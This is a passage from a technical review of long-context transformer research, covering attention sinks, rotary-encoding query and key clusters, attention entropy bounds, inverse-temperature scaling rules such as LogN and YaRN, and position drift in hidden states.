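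The bound grows with depth, number of heads and context length, so Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer inputs. The Llama 3.1 family fits the first prediction. To test the second, the researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same 5 billion tokens, cut into sequences of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became more common as the sequences got longer, then levelled off.

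They also tested the mechanism in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the other tokens' states changed. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. But removing the marker also damages the model. In one of their own small models, which always saw the marker first in training, removing it cut the sink measure from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from this damage.

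Sun and colleagues found that the sink ratio in their 7B models hardly changed when the longest training context rose from 256 tokens (42.1%) to 1,024 (46.3%) and 4,096 (46.0%). But when they left short contexts out of the training loss, the ratio fell to 13.0% with the loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and to 1.2% with only positions 2,048 to 4,096.

They conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction by letting a head ignore distant text. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and the last model never had to predict anything at those positions. The result shows that this model didn't learn to use a sink in short texts, but it may still have used one at 3,000 tokens. Its largest activation stayed high, at 7,193, so this is another case of a spike without a sink.

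Rizwan and colleagues also changed the loss, but by task instead of position. When their softmax model was trained to predict every token, it put 31.6% of its attention on the first token. When only the final answer counted toward the loss, this fell to 4.9%, and accuracy on the answer stayed about the same (33.3% against 32.0%). Together the two experiments suggest that sinks arise because the loss includes predictions at many tokens where a head has nothing useful to retrieve. This is compatible with over-mixing, since mixing does only harm at those tokens.

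### Opposed clusters of queries and keys

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and the University at Albany connect the sink to rotary encoding in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*. They use Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B on Wikipedia text.

Wertheimer and colleagues found that, before rotation, all the keys in a head point in nearly the same direction, and so do all the queries. The two clusters lie on different sides of the origin, and the average dot product between them is slightly negative. This differs from the intuitive picture of attention as a search, in which a query points towards the keys that match it and is roughly perpendicular to all the others.

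This works because softmax weights don't change when the same constant is added to every score. Unrelated tokens at $-10$ and a match at 0 give exactly the same weights as unrelated tokens at 0 and a match at 10. With a negative baseline, a key close to the origin can act as a sink, because its dot product with every query is near zero, which is higher than the other keys' negative scores. The first token's key in Llama 3, for example, is unusually short. Sun and colleagues describe a slightly different geometry, in which the sink's key is closer to the queries than the other keys are, but in both descriptions the sink's weight depends on the gap between its score and the other keys' scores.

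As an invented example of how the default works, if the sink scores 0 and 8,191 other tokens score $-11$ each, the sink gets 88% of the attention weight. If one matching token scores 2 instead, it gets 87% and the sink's share falls to 12%, so the head switches from doing nothing to retrieving that token.

Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the first token's key stays short and its score stays near zero at any distance. The other keys are long, and their scores depend heavily on the angles. Within the trained length, the slow rotary pairs turn too little to scatter the clusters, but in a text of 65,536 tokens some keys end up on the same side as the queries. In the invented example, suppose this raises the scores of just 100 keys from $-11$ to 0. The sink's weight then drops to about 1%, and the head averages the values of 100 unrelated tokens.

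### How rotation spreads a cluster

Wertheimer and colleagues use singular values to measure this spreading in all 128 channels of a head at once. Put the keys of $n$ tokens in the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns. The first singular value $\sigma_1$ measures how far the rows extend from the origin along the single direction in which they extend furthest. The second, $\sigma_2$, does the same for the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The *stable rank* compares the total with the largest:

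$$\operatorname{srank}(X) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of the keys is 1 if they all lie on one line through the origin and $d$ if they extend equally in every direction. In Llama 3 before rotation, the first direction accounted for more than 75% of the keys' total squared length on average. A share of 75% corresponds to a stable rank of 1.33.

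Their Lemma 1 starts from an idealised cluster. It assumes that $X$ has rank one, $X = uv^\top$, which means that every key points along the same unit vector $v$ and only its length $u_j$ varies from token to token. The lengths must also stay within fixed bounds and must not fluctuate too much along the text. Let $\alpha_k$ be the length of the part of $v$ that lies in rotary pair $k$, and let $\mathcal R(X)$ be the matrix after rotation. As $n$ grows without limit,

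$$\frac{\sigma_1(\mathcal R(X))}{\sigma_1(X)} \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\max_k \alpha_k .$$

The first singular value therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $\sqrt 2$ and at most $\sqrt d$. Theorem 1 gives the consequence for the stable rank:

$$\frac{\operatorname{srank}(\mathcal R(X))}{\operatorname{srank}(X)} \;\to\; \frac{2}{\max_k \alpha_k^2}, \qquad \text{which lies between } 2 \text{ and } d .$$

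Rotation preserves the length of every key, so the numerator of the stable rank stays the same. Over a long text, each rotary pair spreads its part of the keys evenly around a circle, which splits that part's squared length equally between the pair's two channels. Different pairs rotate at unrelated speeds, so the products between them average to zero. The best single direction then lies inside one pair and captures $\alpha_k^2/2$ of the total instead of all of it. The stable rank doubles if $v$ lies entirely in one pair and grows $d$-fold if $v$ is spread evenly over all of them.

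Real keys are only roughly rank one, a case Wertheimer and colleagues leave open. Real key lengths may also jump from token to token more than the lemma allows, though random jumps would probably cancel out and leave the result intact. A more serious gap is that the formula holds only in the limit, and at 65,536 tokens the slowest pairs in Llama 3 have barely moved, so it doesn't yet apply. The theorem also doesn't cover how the query and key clusters overlap, and the trained length has no special role in it. The evidence on both comes from measurements.

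In Llama 3, rotation reduced the first singular value gently up to about 4,000 tokens and much faster beyond the trained length of 8,192. Within the trained length, rotation increased the angle between the average key and the average query. Past that length, the trend reversed and the two began to align. The reversal came at each model's trained length, about 2,000 tokens in OLMo and 8,000 in Llama 3 and Gemma.

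That pattern resembles the behavior of the dominant rotary pair that Karypis and colleagues found in their models with learned speeds. The pair lowers the scores of earlier tokens throughout the trained window and raises them just beyond it. In both cases, training seems to have set the angles to lower the scores of unrelated tokens at every distance in the trained window.

### The sink's weight past the trained length

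Wertheimer and colleagues then measured the sink directly. In Llama 3, the attention weight on the first token varied widely between texts shorter than 8,192 tokens but showed no clear trend with length. Past that length it fell sharply and decayed towards zero. The highest score any key reached for a given query rose steadily with length, as one would expect if more and more keys aligned with the query by chance.

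Dilution over more tokens could also explain the fall. In the invented example, lengthening the input from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens with all scores unchanged cuts the sink's weight from 88% to 48%. Rizwan and colleagues saw a similar decline in their small ungated model, where the first token's weight fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, even though it grew from about 30 times an even split to 97 times.

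To test whether the sink's weight collapses on long inputs because the softmax contains more tokens, Wertheimer and colleagues took the queries and keys from the same run of Llama 3 and computed the weight without rotating them. It stayed roughly constant at all lengths, even though the softmaxes contained just as many tokens as with rotation, so the rotation must cause the collapse.

Queries and keys before rotation are linear functions of the normalised hidden states, and their clusters held together well past the trained length. The hidden states had therefore not shifted enough to destroy this structure, even in layers that received the output of failing attention. They probably still changed in subtler ways, because a head that should add almost nothing to the residual stream now adds an average of unrelated values.

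### RoPE-ID and what it tests

If the sink fails because the clusters merge, a model should handle longer inputs when the clusters stay partly separated at any length and come as close together during training as they ever will. Wertheimer and colleagues built RoPE-ID (for "in distribution") to meet both conditions. It rotates only half of the channels in each head, so the other half keeps the clusters apart. The rotating pairs take between 32 and 2,048 tokens per turn, so even the slowest completes two turns within the trained length of 4,096 tokens.

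They trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding a planted fact or counting words. For comparison, they trained models that satisfy only one of the two conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of the 1B models in per cent. The last row shows the plain RoPE model with YaRN applied at inference.

| Method | Channels that rotate | Every pair completes a turn in training | 4k tokens | 8k tokens | 16k tokens |
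|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE | all | no | 39.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Fast pairs only | all | yes | 16.04 | 7.60 | 2.37 |
| RoPE on half the channels | half | no | 43.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| RoPE-ID | half | yes | 39.15 | 29.71 | 14.29 |
| RoPE-ID with temperature scaling | half | yes | 39.15 | 35.64 | 30.83 |
| Plain RoPE with YaRN | all | no | 40.24 | 35.55 | 30.25 |

Plain RoPE's score falls from 39.72 to almost zero when the input doubles in length. Both changes are necessary, since a model with only one of them either collapses beyond 4,096 tokens or performs poorly from the start. RoPE-ID also needs temperature scaling, which sharpens attention as the input grows by multiplying the attention scores, by about 1.3 at 16k tokens. Without this scaling, RoPE-ID loses most of its accuracy at that length, and with it, RoPE-ID roughly equals YaRN. Results for the 3B models were similar,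 with scaled RoPE-ID scoring 42.0 at 16k and YaRN 40.1, although YaRN was ahead on LongBench's long-document tasks, by 19.6 to 17.9.

The experiment supports the recipe, but it doesn't show that the sink causes the failure. RoPE-ID also keeps the slow pairs from reaching angles not seen in training, which would help whether or not the sink mattered. The same results could be explained without sinks. Plain RoPE and the half-channel version could fail because their slow pairs reach new angles, and the version with only fast pairs could do badly because its constant rotation scrambles the content of distant tokens.

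Cluster overlap doesn't easily explain why another of Wertheimer and colleagues' variants fails on long inputs. Only an eighth of its channels rotate, so its clusters should stay even further apart than in RoPE-ID, and the rotating pairs are as fast as before. It scored 46.30 at 4k and 35.12 at 8k, then dropped to 2.18 at 16k, even with temperature scaling. They suspect that with so few fast channels, the model learns to infer position from a gradual drift in its hidden states, which doesn't work on longer inputs. They describe their two conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

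The measurements of sink weight also leave open whether the sink's loss of weight causes the failure or results from it. Attention weights sum to 1, so any distant token that scores too high takes weight from the sink. The sink's share would therefore fall in almost every kind of attention failure, including one in which the real harm came from a wrong token displacing the right one. Wertheimer and colleagues repeated the cluster analysis on their own 1B models and found the expected stable separation in RoPE-ID, but they report the sink's weight only for Llama 3.

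The best evidence that the sink matters is indirect. StreamingLLM showed that removing the sink can wreck a model, so a decay towards zero in Llama 3 would probably do serious damage by itself. Qiu and colleagues, cited by Rizwan and colleagues, compared two 15B models, one gated and one ungated, with their context extended past the trained length. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model, which had almost no sink to lose, scored 58.8 on RULER, and the ungated model scored 31.7. Gates change more than the sink, however, so the sink may not explain the whole gap.

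Fine-tuning results at longer lengths hint that more than one thing goes wrong. Wertheimer and colleagues continued training their 1B models at 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the plain model with YaRN scored 12.25 on RULER, RoPE-ID scored 19.78, and RoPE-ID combined with a YaRN-style slowing of its pairs scored 29.23. Combining the methods should have gained little if both repaired the same fault.

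A more direct test would leave the model unchanged and raise only the first token's attention score on a long input until the sink regained its usual weight. If the lost sink is the main cause, most of the accuracy should return. Wertheimer and colleagues mention manually inserted sink tokens as another design but did not try them.

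## Growth of attention entropy with input length

A head whose scores are all correct still has to divide its attention among more tokens when the input gets longer. *Attention entropy* measures how widely it does so. If a token gives the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ to itself and the tokens before it, the entropy in nats is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j .$$

When $m$ tokens share a head's attention weight equally and the rest get none, the entropy is $H = \ln m$, so $e^H$ is the effective number of tokens that the head averages. The largest possible entropy for $n$ tokens is $\ln n$, which is 9.01 for 8,192 tokens and 11.78 for 131,072.

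### A lower bound and where it stops working

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, proved that entropy must grow with length if the attention scores stay within a fixed range. Suppose that every score $w_j$ lies between $-B$ and $B$. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of entropy gives

$$H = \ln \sum_{l} e^{w_l} - \sum_j \alpha_j w_j .$$

The first sum has $n$ terms of at least $e^{-B}$ each, so its logarithm is at least $\ln n - B$. The second sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it is at most $B$. Therefore

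$$H \ge \ln n - 2B .$$

With $B = 2$, an attention head has to average over at least 75 tokens in a 4,096-token text and at least 2,400 in a 131,072-token text.

Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so the *spread* $\delta$ between the highest and lowest scores can replace $2B$ in the bound. Once $\delta$ reaches $\ln n$, the bound is zero or negative and gives no information, since entropy is never negative. At 8,192 tokens, this happens at a spread of about 9.01.

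Some real heads have a spread, the gap between their largest and smallest attention logits, below the natural log of the input length, and others have one above it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread in every head of two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.82. Since $\ln 4000$ is 8.29, a head with Gemma 2B's average spread must average over the equivalent of at least 13 tokens, and it cannot give any one token more than about 7% of its weight. The bound constrains the head with a spread of 14.78 only when the input passes 2.6 million tokens, and the head with a spread of 32.74 only beyond 100 trillion.

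Veličković and colleagues also proved that a transformer cannot escape the bound indefinitely. Because the vocabulary is finite, the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the region containing the averaged vectors, and the feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map a bounded region to another bounded region. The scores in every layer therefore have a maximum spread $\delta$ that does not depend on the input length $n$. No weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, so every weight shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The theorem holds for any softmax head that attends to the whole input, but the numbers above show that the weights may become small only at lengths far beyond any input in use.

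Another theorem by Han and colleagues seems to point the other way, because it shows that a model's scores must grow without limit if the model keeps distinguishing more and more distances between tokens. Rotary scores cannot do this, since rotation cannot raise a score above the product of the lengths of the query and key vectors. At long range, a rotary model must therefore give nearly the same scores to some different distances. Its scores can still grow up to that limit. In Llama 2, the largest scores rose substantially once the text passed the trained length of 4,096 tokens, so a spread measured on short texts may be too small for long ones.

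### Measured entropy in individual heads

In the same Llama 2 experiment, average entropy rose roughly as the logarithm of length, as the bound suggests. But an average over heads can hide large differences between them. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) plotted each head separately for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Entropy settled near 1 in some heads and near 10 in others. These values are probably in bits, since 10 nats would need at least 22,000 tokens and their longest tests used about 16,000. If so, the first group averages over about two tokens and the second over about a thousand.

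A head that stays flat at two effective tokens is consistent with the bound, but it must have a spread of at least $9.01 - 0.69 = 8.3$ at 8,192 tokens, which is above the Gemma averages but well within the measured ranges. Such a head has little margin, and if its spread stays the same as the text gets longer, its entropy must eventually rise.

Wang and colleagues' model has no position encoding and gets token order from the causal mask, so it has no rotary angles that could leave the trained range. It still failed on long inputs. It was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and its perplexity began to climb steeply at about 2,400, compared with roughly 10% past the trained length for a similar model with RoPE. In each model, average attention entropy began to rise more steeply at the same length as perplexity.

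Extra tokens alone should produce a gentle slope rather than a sudden bend. Going from 2,048 to 2,400 tokens raises the maximum entropy by only 0.16 nats, and a head's entropy changes smoothly when its scores are fixed. A likelier cause of the bend is feedback between layers. Slightly more diffuse attention in an early layer alters the hidden states, and later layers then compute worse scores from them.

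### What one leading token loses

Suppose that a single token scores 8 above all the others, which are tied. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + n - 1},$$

or 0.27 for 8,192 tokens and 0.022 for 131,072. The entropy of the head rises from 7.2 to 11.6 nats, almost the maximum. The token is as relevant as before, but it now contributes a twelfth as much to the head's output, and the rest of the output is close to a plain average over the text. An attention sink slows this down in heads with nothing to retrieve, but the sink's own lead has to hold off the same growing crowd.

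The usual remedy is to multiply all scores by an *inverse temperature* $\beta$ before the softmax, which widens every lead. To give the token its old weight when the input grows from $n$ to $n'$ tokens, its new lead $\beta g$ must exceed the old lead $g$ by $\ln(n'/n)$, so

$$\beta \approx 1 + \frac{\ln (n'/n)}{g} .$$

For an input 16 times as long, $\beta$ is about 1.69 for a lead of 4, 1.35 for a lead of 8, and 1.23 for a lead of 12, so no single factor works for all three leads.

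Existing methods multiply attention scores by simple functions of length. LogN, used in the first generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, multiplies them by $\ln n / \ln n_{\text{train}}$ once the input length $n$ exceeds the trained length $n_{\text{train}}$. SSMax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies them by $s \ln n$ at every length, where each head learns its own $s$. Beyond the trained length, the two multipliers therefore grow in the same proportion. YaRN slows some of the rotations and also multiplies both the rotated query and the rotated key by $1 + 0.1 \ln (n'/n_{\text{train}})$, where $n'$ is the extended context length. This multiplies the score by the square of that factor, which is 1.63 for a 16-fold extension.

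The table applies each rule to the leading token, with a trained length of 8,192 and an input of 131,072.

| Rule | Multiplier | Value | Weight of the leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 0.022 |
| Square root of the logarithm | $(\ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}})^{1/2}$ | 1.14 | 0.067 |
| LogN, SSMax | $\ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}}$ | 1.31 | 0.21 |
| Exact restoration for a lead of 8 | $1 + (\ln 16)/8$ | 1.35 | 0.27 |
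| YaRN | $(1 + 0.1 \ln 16)^2$ | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Power of 2.5 | $(\ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}})^{2.5}$ | 1.96 | 0.98 |

In this example, LogN comes close to restoring the token's original weight, while YaRN nearly triples it. YaRN's factor would be exactly right for a token with a lead of 4.4, which would originally have had only 1% of the weight.

### Three theories of how fast to sharpen

Most of the theory is about how $\beta$ should grow as $n$ goes to infinity, usually as some power $\xi$ of $\ln n$. LogN and SSMax have $\xi = 1$ and YaRN has $\xi = 2$. Analyses that treat the scores as random Gaussian numbers give $\xi = 1/2$.

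Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, proved a result for $\xi = 1$ in a model simple enough to solve. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Every token is a vector of length 1 after normalisation, and the cosine between any two tokens is the same number $\rho$. Each token therefore scores $\beta$ with itself and $\rho\beta$ with every other token. If $\beta = \gamma \ln n$, the token's own term in the softmax is $n^{\gamma}$ and the other terms add up to about $n^{1+\rho\gamma}$. The two are equal when

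$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho} .$$

Below this threshold, the other tokens together outweigh the token itself, every weight falls to about $1/n$, and each token's output becomes the average of all the tokens. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention leaves it unchanged. For $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma = 2$. Without a residual connection, the cosine between two output tokens tends to 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at it and 0.5 above it. A residual connection that adds back the input at its original length changes these values to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. Gradients through the attention step vanish below the threshold but not above it.

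Equidistant tokens need at least about as many dimensions as there are tokens, and no real model has that many. Chen and colleagues therefore also allowed the cosines to vary between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. The sharp threshold then becomes a transition zone between $\ln n/(1-\rho_1)$ and $\ln n/(1-\rho_2)$. Inside that zone, under a further assumption about how the tokens group, attention can concentrate on a small set of related tokens, as desired.

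The result supports logarithmic growth for this geometry, but it is weak evidence about trained models. The paper's only experiments used synthetic vectors and a single attention layer. Queries and keys coincide in the paper's model, but in the trained heads that Wertheimer and colleagues examined, they form clusters on different sides of the origin. The paper also presents the theorem as a justification for YaRN, although its table lists YaRN's growth as $(\ln n)^2$.

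Random keys give yet another law. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, fix one query and scatter $n$ keys at random over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. As more keys arrive, some land closer and closer to the query, and $\beta$ has to grow to separate them. Softmax gives comparable weight to the keys within a distance of about $\beta^{-1/2}$ from the query, and the expected number of keys in that area is proportional to $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. Keeping the number constant requires

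$$\beta \propto n^{2/(d-1)} .$$

If $\beta$ grows faster, one key gets all the weight. If it grows more slowly, every weight goes to zero, but the head still averages only over keys near the query as long as $\beta$ grows at all.

The exponent of $n$ is tiny in high dimensions, so this law can grow slowly despite being a power of $n$ rather than of $\ln n$. Making the input 16 times as long multiplies the power of $n$ by 4 in 5 dimensions, 1.34 in 20 and 1.04 in 128, the number of channels in a Llama 3 8B head. The relevant dimension is that of the surface on which the keys actually lie, which can be much smaller than the number of channels. The paper attributes the competing laws to different geometries, and the next result makes that idea precise.

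### Counting the near-competitors

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive the right growth rate directly from a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with no assumption about where the scores come from. Let $z^*$ be the highest score. The *gap-counting function* gives the number of tokens, including the top one, that score within $t$ of it:

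$$N_n(t) = \#\{\, j : z^* - z_j \le t \,\} .$$

A token that trails by $t$ gets $e^{-\beta t}$ times the top token's weight. The $N_n(t)$ tokens within that gap therefore weigh at least $N_n(t)\,e^{-\beta t}$ times as much as the top token, and this number is 1 when $\beta = \ln N_n(t)/t$. The largest such value over all gaps is the critical scale:

$$\Lambda_n = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N_n(t)}{t} .$$

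Their theorem states that if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $\Lambda_n$ as $n$ increases, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero, so the head no longer separates its best candidates. If $\beta$ grows faster than $\Lambda_n$, the entropy goes to zero and one token receives all the attention weight. To avoid both outcomes, $\beta$ must grow at the same rate as $\Lambda_n$. The theorem excludes exact ties for the top score, which increasing $\beta$ cannot break.

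For the token that leads by 8, the count jumps from 1 to $n$ at $t = 8$, so $\Lambda_n = (\ln n)/8$. $\Lambda_n$ is 1.13 for 8,192 tokens and 1.47 for 131,072, and the ratio between them, 1.31, is LogN's multiplier. Restoring the token's weight exactly takes a multiplier of 1.35, because the theorem determines only the long-run growth rate.

The other exponents come from other patterns of gaps. With independent Gaussian scores, the highest of $n$ scores rises as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so the gap between it and a typical score widens. The ratio $\ln n/\sqrt{2\ln n}$ then grows only as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, and $\xi$ is $1/2$. If more tokens that score close to the top one keep appearing as the text gets longer, the gap $t$ shrinks while the count stays the same or grows, and $\xi$ can exceed 1.

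Hayase and Karakida use "rank collapse" for attention weights that become uniform, while Chen and colleagues use it for tokens whose vectors converge to a single direction. This report uses the second meaning. Uniform weights push the vectors together, but they don't necessarily make them converge, because a residual connection can keep them apart.

### Tests on trained models

If the theory is right, $\Lambda_n$ computed from a model's scores should predict which sharpening works best. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a trained length of 8,192, on books and mathematical papers at lengths up to 32,768. They adjusted the base of the rotary encoding to the length and multiplied the scores by $(\ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}})^{\xi}$ for different values of $\xi$. Perplexity was lowest at exponents of 2 to 2.5, depending on the length. Qwen's LogN rule, which uses an exponent of 1,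 sharpened the scores too little.

They then estimated the growth of $\Lambda_n$ from the unmultiplied scores. At 16,384 tokens, the estimated exponents were 2.31 for books and 2.33 for papers, while an exponent of 2.5 gave the best perplexity. At 32,768 tokens, the estimates were 1.76 and 1.74, while an exponent of 2 gave the best perplexity.

The other test repeated the experiment that led Nakanishi to SSMax. It used GPT models with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on sequences of 1,024 tokens with a learnable inverse temperature for each position. The learned values grew with an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5, and the exponents estimated from the scores were 0.52 to 0.69. These are below LogN's exponent of 1, while the exponent in the first test was above it. The theory correctly predicted whether the exponent would be above or below 1 in each test.

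The agreement is encouraging, but the measured exponents are less certain than their reported precision suggests. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, $\ln n$ grows by only 15%, so exponents of 1, 2 and 2.5 correspond to multipliers of 1.15, 1.33 and 1.43. The estimate for Qwen also fell from 2.3 to 1.75 when the length doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a single power law. For the small GPT models, the exponent depends on fitting choices. Excluding positions below 200 instead of below 64 raised the learned exponent from 0.38 to 0.48 on one dataset and from 0.47 to 0.62 on the other. Allowing a constant term in the fit, as Nakanishi did, removed any stable trend.

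In Qwen, $\Lambda_n$ can depend on only a few top-scoring tokens. In a representative row of scores at 32,768 tokens, it is 4.22 and is set by about four tokens within 0.33 of the top score. Failing to separate these tokens may do no harm, for instance if all four belong to the same relevant phrase. A critical scale set by a few near-ties can also miss the effect of many irrelevant tokens, such as the 131,071 that caused the damage in the worked example. Hayase and Karakida address this by setting $\beta$ to different multiples of $\Lambda_n$ in the Qwen rows. At one tenth of $\Lambda_n$, about 90% of the rows had no weight above $1/\ln n$, or roughly 0.1. The median top weight was 0.40 to 0.45 at $\Lambda_n$ and about 0.96 at four times $\Lambda_n$. The scale therefore does mark a transition from diffuse to concentrated attention in this model.

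The model without position encoding independently supports an exponent near 2. Wang and colleagues found that it needed its attention scores multiplied by about 1.2 to run at twice its trained length, 1.5 at four times and 1.8 at eight times. These factors correspond to $\ln n/\ln 2048$ raised to the powers 2.1, 2.4 and 2.4. They were not looking for a power law, and the model has no rotary angles to complicate the comparison.

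The tests favour YaRN's stronger sharpening over LogN for models whose weights stay fixed, at up to about eight times the trained context length. The small GPT models learned much less sharpening, but their weights could adapt to long inputs during training, so the two results do not conflict. Neither gives a reason to expect one exponent for all models.

### What sharpening repairs

In the model without position encoding, sharpening alone repaired most of the failure at twice the trained length. Its perplexity on books was 14.6 at 2,048 tokens and 326.9 at 4,096. Multiplying the scores by 1.2 lowered the second figure to 16.0. Longer extensions worked less well and had a cost on short inputs:

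| Multiplier on all scores | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 198.8 |

A multiplier of 1.8 doubles the perplexity at the trained length and leaves it at 199 for 16,384 tokens, so it only partly succeeds in extending the context eightfold. Wang and colleagues expected one factor to be too coarse for heads whose entropies differ so much. They gave each of the 704 heads its own factor and tuned the factors on 30 million tokens, 0.03% of the pre-training data, with all other weights frozen. Perplexity at the four lengths was then 18.3, 19.0, 18.8 and 30.4. Within a layer, the heads with the most concentrated attention received the largest factors, as expected if dilution harms them most.

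They also tried to avoid hurting performance on short inputs by sharpening attention only at positions beyond 2,048, or by increasing the sharpening factor with position. Neither worked better than using one factor for all positions. They guess that diffuse attention at early positions produces states that later tokens cannot attend to sharply, which fits the feedback between layers that the bend in the entropy curve suggests.

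The same method failed with RoPE, where multipliers from 0.8 to 1.4 barely moved the bend in the entropy curve. This is expected if unseen rotary angles cause the first failure, because sharpening also strengthens the scores that those angles have corrupted. Once the angles are controlled, dilution becomes visible, which is why RoPE-ID still needed sharper attention to keep most of its accuracy at 16,000 tokens.

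Han and colleagues separated the two causes in a similar way. They ran the first LLaMA model, which has a trained length of 2,048 tokens, on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. When they limited the number of tokens each head could see but left the distances unchanged, the loss rose sharply just past the trained length. When they capped all distances at 2,048 but let each head see the whole text, the loss rose more gradually and kept rising. Only the two changes together kept it stable. They attribute the gradual rise to the number of tokens, but some of it may come from the capping, which makes all tokens more than 2,048 positions back appear to be at the same distance, so the model loses their order.

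### Sharper scores or fewer competitors

Sharpening attention helps only when the right token has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16, then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. They then adjusted the temperature for each input according to the entropy of its attention weights, sharpening more when attention was more diffuse. This helped most at 1,024 items, where accuracy rose to 57.7%. At 16,384 items, accuracy rose only to 14.0%.

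The small gain suggests that dilution was not the main problem. The item values came from the same distribution at every size, so in a larger set the next-largest values are closer to the maximum, and a head trained on 16 items probably ranks some of them first. Sharpening then moves the weight to the wrong item. Results were better when the model could adapt to the new temperature during training. Gemma 2B fine-tuned on thirty algorithmic tasks with the adaptive temperature built in beat the ordinary version on nearly all of them.

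Another approach is to reduce the number of tokens competing for attention. LM-Infinite lets each head see only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, up to the trained length, plus optionally the five highest-scoring tokens in between. Han and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 on *passkey retrieval*, which requires finding a number hidden in a long irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, the unmodified model scored 0%, a model given only the last 4,096 tokens scored 27.3%, and LM-Infinite scored 79.1%. In a separate comparison on validation data, accuracy was 69% with one token from the middle, 81% with five and 73% with 200. One token is too few to carry a whole passkey, and 200 evidently distract the model again. LM-Infinite also kept its prediction loss stable on a text of 200 million tokens, but that test left out the tokens from the middle, so it is little evidence of whether the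 method can find information in such a text.

Replacing the softmax would achieve something similar inside the attention formula. The *entmax* family gives a token with score $z_j$ the weight

$$p_j = \big[(a-1)\,z_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(a-1)} ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is whatever number makes the weights sum to 1. As $a$ approaches 1 this becomes the softmax, and $a = 2$ gives sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. For any $a$ above 1, tokens that trail far enough get a weight of exactly zero. With $a = 1.5$, a token that leads by 2 or more takes all the weight, so the token with a lead of 8 would have a weight of 1 at 8,192 tokens and at 131,072.

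Under entmax with $a = 1.5$, the highest-scoring token keeps a substantial weight as the input grows, even if its lead is too small to reduce the other weights to zero. If its score is 1 above the rest, which are tied, its weight is 26% at 8,192 tokens and 25% at 131,072, and it never falls below a quarter. Under softmax, its weight at the same lengths would be 0.03% and 0.002%. The entropy under entmax still grows, because the remaining weight, about three quarters, spreads over all the other tokens.

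Veličković and colleagues list sparse attention of this type among the designs their theorem does not cover, together with sigmoid and linear attention, whose weights do not have to sum to 1. But without a fixed total, a head has more difficulty ranking tokens against each other. Under entmax, a token with zero weight sends no gradient back through that head, so a head that wrongly excludes a token gets no direct signal to correct the mistake. And if a rotary angle not seen in training raises the wrong token's score 2 points above the right one's, entmax with $a = 1.5$ gives the right token zero weight, whereas softmax would give it some.

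## Drift of residual-stream means and norms with position

RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so the rotation itself does not add a token's position to the residual stream. The hidden states of RoPE models still depend on position, even in short texts, and past the trained length this dependence produces states that did not occur in training.

### How position reaches the hidden states

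The first token is the simplest source. Since it attends only to itself, an opening marker shared by all texts has the same state in all of them, and its value $v_0$ in each head is a constant vector. Counting positions from 0, the average output of a head at position $i$ over many texts is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha_{i0}]\,v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{ij}v_j] .$$

If all attention scores are equal, the weight on the marker's value $v_0$ falls from one half at position 1 to 1% at position 99 and 0.01% at position 9,999. The average output therefore moves from $v_0$ towards the average value of ordinary tokens, quickly at first and then hardly at all. A head that uses the marker as a sink keeps this weight high for much longer. If the sink then loses its weight past the trained length, as it does in Llama 3, the average output moves again.

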